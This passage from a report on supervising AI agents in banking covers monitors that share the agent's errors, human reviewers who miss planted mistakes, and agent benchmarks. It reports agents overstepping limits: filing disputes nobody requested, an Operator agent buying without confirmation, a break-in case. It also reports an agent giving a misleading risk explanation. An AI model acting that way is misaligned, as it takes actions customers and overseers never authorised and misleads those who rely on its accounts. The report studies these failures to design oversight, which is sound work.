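That calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every mistake the agent makes. If the two run on similar models, they may misread the same evidence in the same way. Suppose half of the 40 mistakes come from misreadings that the monitor shares. It would then catch 18 and miss 22, over five times as many as it missed before. The number of alerts would also fall from 115 to 97, which managers could easily mistake for an improvement.

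Research on language models suggests that this is a real problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same supplier or with the same design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different suppliers. Buying the monitor from another company may therefore help less than a bank would hope.

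*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Neither study tested a bank's monitor. A 60% match on wrong answers doesn't mean a monitor would miss 60% of an agent's mistakes, because the figure counts only questions that both models got wrong. A monitor's task is also easier in some ways, since it can check a finished decision against the records instead of working out the answer itself. Still, the research gives a bank good reason not to trust an estimate made by multiplying the agent's error rate by the monitor's.

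The bank can make the agent and its monitor less likely to share the same errors by using a different kind of check. Ordinary software, for example, can compare the delivery address with the customer's address without repeating a language model's misreading of a message. The monitor should also read the original records, because the agent's summary may omit a fact the agent overlooked.

Most importantly, the bank should test the monitor on mistakes its own agent has made. Invented errors are often more obvious, so a monitor that catches 95% of them may do much worse on real ones. To find the real mistakes, people have to decide a sample of unflagged cases from scratch. Automated supervision therefore needs some human review, although far less than if people approved every case.

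Someone also has to act on what the monitor finds. Pan writes in The Business Times that he asked a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's authority immediately when circumstances changed. The banker found the question difficult and thought it needed more analysis.

### A complaint has no price

The trading precedent is weakest where a case can't be reduced to numbers. An order has a price, a quantity and a limit. Software can compare the price with the market before the order goes out, and the firm can measure its gain or loss within seconds. Software has no market price to check against when it handles a complaint about rude treatment or a loan application from someone with an irregular income.

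A wrong refusal may also never be discovered. A bank eventually finds out if it lends to someone who can't repay, but it usually never learns that it refused someone who would have repaid. It also usually doesn't learn of its mistake when a customer accepts a wrong refusal of her £400 claim because she has no time to appeal.

The controls that Knight lacked would also miss this kind of error, because they stop software from doing too much, such as sending too many orders or spending too much money. A disputes agent that refused every claim would never exceed its refund limit, and might even look like the bank's best agent on a cost report. The bank also keeps the customer's money when it wrongly refuses a claim, whereas Knight bore most of the cost of its own failure.

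Supporters can reply that human decisions don't have a market price either. A bank that leaves complaints to staff also has to judge their decisions by appeals, sample checks and comparisons between similar customers. It can apply the same tests to an agent, probably more cheaply, because it can rerun the agent on old cases. Andrea Del Miglio, another McKinsey partner, adds that agents, unlike people, leave a full audit trail of their actions. The trail makes it easier to find every similar case after a customer proves that a refusal was wrong, though it won't establish that a refusal was fair.

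This reply is good where the bank collects the evidence. For instance, the bank could have handlers decide 200 claims a month without seeing the agent's answers. If they would have paid too many of the claims the agent refused, the bank could withdraw the agent's right to refuse claims. Trading firms get comparable evidence from the market automatically, but a bank has to pay people to produce it, and can't safely let an agent refuse claims alone until it does.

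## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Under all three positions, people check some of an agent's work, but this protects customers only if the reviewers notice when the agent is wrong. In recent experiments, people who supervised AI agents missed about 40% to 60% of the mistakes researchers had planted, and they often felt confident about their checks. Few of these experiments involved bank staff, who may do better.

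### Why people miss mistakes

The concern is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Her argument, as summarised in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), is that automation turns people into supervisors while reducing the experience they need to step in when it fails.

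*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it even though it works. A handler who relies too much on the disputes agent will approve its wrong refusals, while one who distrusts it will overturn correct ones.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, gets worse when disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A bank creates the same problem if a reviewer can accept an agent's refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it.

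Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. If 2% of the agent's proposed refusals are wrong, a handler who checks 43 files a day sees fewer than one wrong refusal a day on average. Each correct file gives her another reason to trust the next one. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about using AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

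Speed targets make reviewers even less likely to catch an agent's mistakes. If a bank rewards handlers for closing files, one who spends 20 minutes on a doubtful refusal falls behind, and her manager may never find out that she was right to question it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

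The handler also usually works from a file that the agent wrote. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 technology workers use a web-browsing agent. One participant, who had asked for extra items with a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had put three things in the basket and believed it, though there were only two. In a harder task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

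When people in the follow-up studies accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A disputes agent could write a sensible explanation of why the customer probably made the £400 payment herself, without checking whose phone placed the order. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only their output.

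### Experiments with AI agents

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden error in the other two. The instructions warned that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

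Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden errors and beginners caught 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so a bank should probably choose reviewers who know about card disputes over those who know about AI.

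Claims handlers might catch more or fewer mistakes than these programmers did. The programmers were working on code they would never use, so they had less reason to be careful than someone deciding a real customer's claim. But two thirds of their tasks contained an error, which should have made them more suspicious than a handler who sees a wrong refusal every day or two.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to an approval screen. In the study, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks. Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary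 ones. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

Some of these approvals reflected differences of opinion. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action raises the share blocked to about 68%. The money was also imaginary, and people were supervising their own assistant. Yan's results may therefore be a better guide to how customers would approve payments by a personal agent than to how handlers would check a bank's agent.

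### Bank staff and AI advice

The best experiment with bank staff found that they followed AI advice too little. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Of these, 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources. Each banker chose between two loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier received a small sum in a game and decided how much to pay back. The bankers' pay depended on those repayments.

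Some participants decided alone, while others got recommendations from either a model that used gender and nationality or a "fair" model that didn't. The researchers told them which model they had. Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Even when a model clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice.

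Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. Participants overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences about applicants. They rejected much of the useful advice, yet the discriminatory model still shifted their choices against women and Italians. The study's design limits how far this applies to agents, because a recommendation about two strangers in a game is easier to ignore than a finished case file with a letter ready to send.

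A field experiment at a large European savings bank was more reassuring. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice, so these bankers weren't spoiling good advice with needless changes. But the experiment doesn't show how many bad recommendations they would have stopped.

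Research also suggests professionals are less prone to automation bias in their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answers. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job.

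None of this measures how well a bank's own handlers catch an agent's mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks. Even *PixSim* (2026), a detailed simulator of fraud in instant payments, has to assume how well analysts perform. It assumes they stop 50 to 85% of fraudulent payments, depending on the type of fraud, and wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate ones.

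### Two measures of a reviewer

Like *PixSim*, a bank needs to distinguish a reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals she stops, from the share of right proposals she overturns. A reviewer who rejected every proposal would have a perfect catch rate but would also overturn every right proposal.

Suppose the disputes agent proposes 10,000 refusals, which is about a month's worth at 300 a day, and 200 of them are wrong. The result depends heavily on the second figure:

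| Reviewer | Wrong refusals stopped | Right refusals overturned | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Stops 60%, overturns 6% | 120 | 588 | 668 |
| Stops 60%, overturns 3% | 120 | 294 | 374 |
| Stops 60%, overturns 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 129 |
| Stops 90%, overturns 0.5% | 180 | 49 | 69 |

The second reviewer performs roughly like the people in Yan's experiment who approved every action, and she leaves more than three times as many wrong outcomes as no review at all. She is right about most files, but the agent was right about 98% of them to begin with. Review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if:

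Catch rate × share of proposals that are wrong > overturn rate × share that are right

If a reviewer stops 60% of an agent's wrong proposals and overturns 3% of its correct ones, the agent has to be wrong in nearly 5% of its proposals before her review reduces total errors. As the agent improves, reviewers have to overturn a smaller share of its correct proposals for review to keep reducing errors.

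The two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful, though. When a handler overturns a correct refusal, the bank pays £400 it didn't owe, but when she misses a wrong one, a customer loses £400 that she may need for rent. The second reviewer pays nearly five unjustified claims for each wrong refusal she corrects, which is probably too many. The fourth pays about two for every five she corrects, and a bank could reasonably accept that record even if she caught no more errors. An unnecessary intervention is worse for a payment like Amir's £1,300 transfer, because it harms the customer. If the investigator overturns the agent's correct proposal to release the money, Amir's sister can't pay the landlord.

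A bank also can't assume that detection rates from an experiment will hold when errors are rare. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested professional fraud analysts on samples in which half the transactions were fraudulent, which gives researchers enough fraud cases to measure. But an analyst who knows that fraud is common may look harder and refuse more payments than she would on an ordinary day.

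Both measures require someone to know the right answer. That is often possible for a disputed payment, since the delivery record or the shop's reply may settle it. It's harder when people disagree about what is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that without an agreed correct outcome, it is hard to tell whether a machine has unduly influenced the reviewer.

### What improves review

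Choosing the right cases for human review can help a great deal, even if the reviewers get no better. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a company that scores each transaction for fraud from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves transactions that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts mostly see the uncertain transactions in between.

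Suppose the bank could pick out 1,500 doubtful refusals in the same way, and these included 150 of the 200 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong refusals and overturns 3% of correct ones would then fix 90 errors and introduce about 40. She would miss another 60, and 50 would never reach her, so about 150 wrong outcomes would remain. That is fewer than the 374 that would remain if she reviewed all 10,000 refusals, and she would review only 15% as many cases.

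How many cases people must review depends on how well the bank can identify the doubtful ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 cases in every 10,000.

Fewer requests alone don't seem to make people more careful. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight harmless actions and asked the 44 participants about only ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that had to approve all 18 actions. Choosing which actions to send for review helps because reviewers see more of the errors, but they still have to recognise them.

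A bank can also have the handler read the card record and the customer's messages and record her own decision before she sees the agent's proposal. EthicAI, a British firm that sells AI assurance, recommended this for critical decisions in its response to the Financial Stability Board's June draft. Research on lending offers encouraging but indirect evidence. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Hiding the recommendation until they had decided is a stronger measure and could have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

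Handlers take longer when they decide before seeing the agent's answer, because they have to investigate the case themselves. A bank might reserve this approach for loan refusals and frozen accounts, where a mistake does the most harm.

Reviewers can add more if they have information the agent lacks. *The Value of Man in AI Man* studies a small-business lender that let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then returned the final decision to loan officers. Each officer now interviews the borrower briefly online before accepting or changing the AI's recommendation. The study compares profits only on approved loans, so it can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

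A bank can also use the errors it plants to train its handlers, by telling them afterwards which ones they missed. It has to make sure that no decision containing a planted error reaches a customer. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group that didn't see its results.

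Reviewers may not stay alert for long after seeing a mistake. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and visible failures made no difference to detection overall. Still, a bank that plants one error a month shouldn't expect it to keep reviewers alert all month.

Improving the screen reviewers use has had disappointing results so far. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed and they were more confident when they missed an error. Clear approval requests are still better than obscure ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with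 user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

Making the handler check something specific would be more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed errors often ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them. Before the handler approves the £400 refusal, the bank could make her open the shop's order record and enter which device placed the order, since the decision depends on that fact.

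Banks should also reward reviewers for quality, but they need to measure it carefully. In an experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. A bank that judged reviewers only by its losses would give them a similar reason not to look for unfairness. Banks should also count wrong refusals when they assess reviewers, and protect those who often disagree with the agent for good reason.

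### Working review or rubber-stamping

A 99% approval rate is consistent with an excellent agent and with a handler who isn't checking. Suppose three handlers each review 10,000 proposed refusals and reject 100:

| Handler | Wrong refusals proposed | Wrong refusals stopped | Right refusals overturned | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
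| Carla | 500 | 5 | 95 | 590 |

Anna makes no mistakes. Ben is right whenever he objects but misses four errors in five, and Carla's choices are no better than random. A lower approval rate wouldn't prove that review works either, since a reviewer can reject many files for bad reasons. The Financial Stability Board therefore advised firms in its June draft to investigate frequent overrides too.

To tell these handlers apart, the bank needs to estimate both the catch rate and the overturn rate. It can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, and the overturn rate by having a second handler decide a sample of the rejected files blind. Checking approved files in the same way is worthwhile but slow, because a sample of 500 approvals from the handler with a 60% catch rate and a 3% overturn rate would contain only about four wrong refusals.

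The bank also needs to plant enough errors to draw a conclusion. If a handler catches eight out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If a team catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. It makes sense to assess the whole team each month before judging one person on a bad week.

Asking handlers how well they are doing won't help much. Most of the programmers who missed hidden errors were confident, and Yan's participants reported high levels of control even under the design that blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Counting clicks is no better, since people who caught the hidden error in the programming experiment spent 62% of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Very short reviews are a warning sign, but a compulsory five-minute wait would only teach handlers to leave the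 file open without reading it.

Another test is whether handlers reject more of the agent's proposals after a model update makes it worse. If successful customer appeals double after an update while handlers still approve 99% of proposals, the handlers probably aren't catching the new mistakes.

People can also pay attention without rejecting many actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Pan argued in The Business Times that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

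A bank should be especially careful about using past approvals to justify giving an agent more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises this problem with software that learns from people's earlier permission decisions. If a tired handler has approved 500 refusals without reading them, the software could treat her approvals as evidence that it no longer needs to ask.

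## How reliable agents are, and whether they escalate when they should

A bank needs fewer reviewers if its agent rarely makes mistakes, or if the agent escalates the cases it would get wrong. Current agents aren't good enough at either to settle a wide range of banking cases alone. On the most relevant public test, the best agents complete about half the tasks. Their stated confidence has become more accurate, but it doesn't reliably identify the cases they got wrong.

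### Customer service at an invented fintech

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces τ-Banking, a test built around an invented fintech with 698 internal documents. In each of 97 tasks, such as disputing a payment or replacing a card, the agent deals with a customer played by another language model. The agent has to find the fintech's rules in the documents, along with many of the tools it needs. An average task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten actions.

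In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze her card. Given her recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. Software then checks the fintech's records, and the agent passes only if they match the correct result.

Shi and colleagues published the first of the three available sets of results in March 2026. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, published an update, *τ-knowledge*, that covers models released in the following months. *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has the latest scores.

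| Date | Tested by | Best model | Passed on one attempt | Passed on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Later in 2026 | Sierra | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not given |

With a different search tool, GPT-5.2 passed all four attempts on 13.4% of tasks. The December score comes from separate tests, so part of the apparent improvement since Sierra's update may reflect differences in how each organisation ran its tests. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind Qwen3.8 Max. With only 97 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so this evidence isn't enough for a bank to choose between these three models.

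The scores are low partly because one mistake fails the whole task. If an agent got each action right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete ten actions without an error 60% of the time, and 33 actions, the most any task requires, 18% of the time.

Agents often fail even when they don't have to search for the right rule. When Shi and colleagues gave them exactly the documents each task required, the best score in March rose to 39.7%. Some models could process all 698 documents at once, but the best of these passed only about 12% of the tasks that way, probably because the relevant rules were harder to pick out.

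A disputes agent has a narrower job than the whole support desk, so these scores don't predict how often it would succeed. According to Sierra, leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in older airline, retail and telecom tests, where the agent gets most of the procedures at the start. But *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback, argues that τ-Banking is closer to most real deployments, because firms rely on internal knowledge that wasn't in a model's training data.

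### Spreadsheets, alerts and claims

Agents do better at answering quantitative questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* tests them on the kind a business analyst would face, using spreadsheets and documents. Its published examples use accounts of American public health spending, so it is closer to a financial analyst's work than to loan decisions.

Each model attempts 80 tasks five times. In early December 2026, Inkling 2 Small had the highest average score, at 71.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, solving 62.5% of tasks on all five attempts. A bank that chose by average score would pick a different model from one that chose by consistency.

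A widely discussed University of Chicago paper on how well language models analyse financial statements was withdrawn after a co-author reported inconsistencies when replicating it, and Sisodia excludes it.

Public tests cover back-office work less well. Of the 40 or so evaluations that Artificial Analysis lists, none is dedicated to clearing money-laundering alerts or reconciling accounts. The one most relevant to insurance claims checks whether a model can follow long medical records, as claims reviewers must. A bank that wants an agent to clear alerts will probably need its own test based on past cases. But it may not know the right answers for those cases, because it rarely finds out whether the activity behind a closed alert was innocent.

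### Why a 90% success rate can mislead

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). A bank decides each dispute only once, so it may not be obvious why the eight-attempt figure matters.

Suppose two agents each get 90% of the day's 4,000 disputes right. One gets every dispute over a joint account wrong, and those make up 10% of the total. The other makes its mistakes at random. Both make 400 mistakes a day, but the bank can eliminate the first agent's mistakes by sending those disputes to a handler. The bank couldn't write such a rule for the second agent, which could also give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

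Consistent mistakes are dangerous in another way. If an agent always mishandles joint accounts, for example, every customer who has one gets the wrong answer until somebody notices. But consistent mistakes are easier to find, since a handful of appeals from those customers would reveal the pattern.

Real agents fall between these two. The table includes results from CAR-bench, a benchmark for voice assistants in cars, because it also measures repeated success. The last column shows the expected result if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success.

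| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt | Every attempt if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Banking, with the right documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 26.8% of tasks, four attempts | 2.5% |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% of tasks, four attempts | 2.0% |
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% of tasks, three attempts | 30% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | GPT-6.2 Astra | At most 71.3% | 62.5% of tasks, five attempts | At most 18% |

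The agents passed repeated attempts at the same task much more often than they would have if the attempts were independent, because some tasks were easy for them every time and others were nearly impossible. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can therefore understate an agent's reliability. But GPT-5.5 was still far from dependable. After passing a τ-Banking task once, it had only about a 55% chance of passing all of the next three attempts (20.6 divided by 37.4).

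The analyst tests show a similar problem. Inkling 2 Mini solved 73 of the 80 tasks at least once, but it can't have solved more than 49 of them every time, because GPT-6.2 Astra took the top three places on that measure. So on at least 24 tasks, whether a user got the right answer depended on which attempt she saw.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied this across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using a customer service test set in an airline and a test of general office and web tasks. For each task they calculated:

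Consistency = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five attempts and 0.36 if it succeeds on four. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. Over the two years, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach the same task.

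Rabanser and colleagues turned off, where possible, the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Results still varied because of factors such as tiny rounding differences and how busy the supplier's computers were, so a bank can't make an agent fully repeatable by changing that setting.

The models handled technical faults well, such as a database that failed to respond, but many were sensitive to wording. A customer who writes "I never bought this" might get a different result from one who writes "I don't recognise this payment". In the airline tasks, every model's most common rule breach was an incorrect charge or refund. Severe breaches were rare, and the newest models broke the rules least often.

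### An AI agent manages a bank's cash

In an early experiment on payments between banks, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked ChatGPT's o3 model to act as a cash manager. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published their paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*. Large payments between banks settle one at a time, and each bank needs money available to cover them. Setting money aside is expensive, but having too little delays payments. Banks also reuse money they receive from other banks during the day.

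The agent faced three situations, ten times each:

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next. | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10, with $1 and $2 payments waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
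| The bank must decide how much money to set aside before several uncertain payments in and out. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that a general-purpose model can follow sensible cash management practices without special training. They also found that its answers stayed stable when they changed the wording or scaled the amounts up to billions of dollars, though stable answers aren't necessarily good ones. When they cut the chance of the urgent payment in the first situation to 0.1%, the agent still held back both small payments in seven runs out of ten, which may be too cautious, depending on what the delay costs.

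In the second situation, the agent usually sent the $1 payment, which was the second-best choice. The bank could then cover the urgent $10 payment only if the expected $2 arrived. Sending the $2 payment instead would have carried the same risk and settled twice as much money. Aldasoro and Desai also note that the agent's decision wasn't fully optimal.

In the third situation, $5 was a reasonable amount to set aside, but the agent's explanation was wrong. The bank expected two incoming payments of $5, each with a 99% chance of arriving, and had a 90% chance of needing to make an urgent $10 payment. A summary of the agent's reasoning put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%, based on the risk that both incoming payments would fail. But the bank would be short if even one failed. The chance that it would need the $10 and at least one incoming payment would fail is about 1.8%, or 40 times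 the agent's figure. A manager who relied on the explanation would approve a sensible decision while greatly underestimating the risk.

The experiment was also much simpler than a bank's treasury. Each question described the whole situation in a few sentences, no real money moved, and only one bank was making decisions. *From prompts to payments*, a later policy brief by Aldasoro and Desai, warns that banks with similar models could behave alike. If every bank held back payments to protect its own cash, none would receive the money it was waiting for. The brief recommends starting with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and keeping people in the loop.

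### Recognising an unusual case

To escalate the claim of the customer who mentioned a call from the bank's security team, the disputes agent has to notice the remark, connect it with scams, recognise that the usual approach to a £400 claim no longer fits, and stop before it sends a refusal. Fixed rules can force it to stop in situations the bank anticipated, but in others the bank depends on the agent's judgement.

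Aldasoro and Desai tested something like this by having an agent complete an online form by itself. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag them. It tended to ask for human help with suspicious payments like these, which is encouraging, though the paper gives no rate. The form also made the task easier by listing verification as an option and asking the agent to choose, whereas a live agent has to realise for itself that there is a question to ask.

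Agents do much worse when a request is unclear or they lack something they need. In CAR-bench's results from spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80% of ordinary tasks in all three attempts, but only 46% of tasks with an ambiguous request, where the agent has to find out what the user means, and 48% of tasks that test whether it tells the user it can't do something. Newer models may do better, and CAR-bench tests a car assistant rather than a disputes agent, but bank customers also make ambiguous requests. For example, a customer who writes "cancel it" could mean her card, her claim or her account.

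Shi and colleagues found similar behaviour in τ-Banking. Poor searching and unjustified assumptions accounted for about 23% of the failures they analysed. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards. In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it. In one task, the bank's system showed that a dispute was still under review, but the customer said the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many agents paid her.

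In Sierra's tests, when a customer became increasingly frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched again for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models carried on with their original plan. A bank can help by making the procedure easy to find, but the agent still has to look for it.

### Doing more than the customer asked

Sierra also found that many models did what the customer asked and then added something she hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when she only wanted a replacement card. A dispute starts a claim against a shop and can delay the customer's other requests. In τ-Banking, for example, the fintech automatically rejects a customer's request for a higher credit limit while she has a dispute open.

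Agents have also exceeded their authority outside tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the required user confirmation. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, mentioned earlier, was a far more serious case.

Taking an unauthorised action is a different problem from giving a wrong answer. An agent can settle 99% of disputes correctly and still be unsuitable for a payment system if the other 1% include actions it wasn't authorised to take. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide rare but severe failures.

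### Using confidence to choose which cases to pass on

One way to decide when an agent should escalate is to have it estimate the chance that its answer is right. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

To choose which cases to escalate, a bank most needs discrimination, meaning that the agent's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an agent decides 90% of disputes correctly and reports 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the bank choose which disputes to send to a handler.

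If the agent does discriminate well, it makes fewer mistakes as it passes on more cases. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 disputes of which the agent would get 100 wrong:

| The agent passes on | Cases passed on | Cases the agent settles | Mistakes in those cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Cases with confidence below 70% | 80 | 920 | 67 | 7.3% |
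| Cases with confidence below 85% | 200 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Cases with confidence below 95% | 500 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

The 80 least certain cases contain 33 mistakes, so handlers would find a mistake in about two cases out of five. Raising the limit from 85% to 95% sends them another 300 cases with only 30 mistakes, or one in ten. The last ten mistakes are the hardest to catch because the agent was at least 95% confident about each of them. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, passing on 200 cases would remove only about 20 mistakes, and the error rate would stay at 10%.

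Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved in the airline tasks but not much in the general office tasks, and some of the newest models were worse. A bank therefore can't assume that confidence scores that work for card disputes will also work for loan applications.

Each agent also reported its confidence after finishing the task. For a disputed payment, that would be after the refund had left the bank. A bank would need the confidence score before the agent acted, when the agent may know less about what could go wrong, so the bank should test the score at that point.

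### Repeating the case, or training the agent to stop

A bank can also run the agent several times on the same dispute, without letting it pay anyone, and escalate the case if the answers differ. If each run costs 25p, three runs cost 75p, much less than the £5 of a handler's time in the earlier example.

Suppose the agent always gets 200 of the day's 4,000 disputes wrong and has an even chance of getting another 400 right. A single run would produce about 400 mistakes. With three runs, the agent would give conflicting answers on about 300 of the 400 uncertain disputes, and handlers would decide those. It would still give the same wrong answer all three times on about 50 of the uncertain disputes and on the 200 it always gets wrong. Reviewing 7.5% of cases would reduce the bank's mistakes from about 400 to about 250.

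Repeated runs therefore catch answers that change from run to run but miss mistakes the agent makes in most runs, like its usual choice in the second cash management situation. Using a different model for one of the runs might catch more mistakes, although models tend to share some errors.

Another approach is to train the model to abstain, or pass the case on, when it is likely to be wrong. If training rewards right answers but gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, the model does best by always guessing, because a guess might earn points. If a right answer instead earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and an abstention earns nothing, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

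The penalty for a mistake has to reflect the type of decision. The disputes agent, for example, could lose more points for wrongly refusing a claim than for wrongly paying £20. But a heavy penalty can also teach an agent to escalate almost everything, because an agent that escalates every case never makes a mistake. A bank should test the agent on both ordinary and unusual cases, and count how many of each it escalates.

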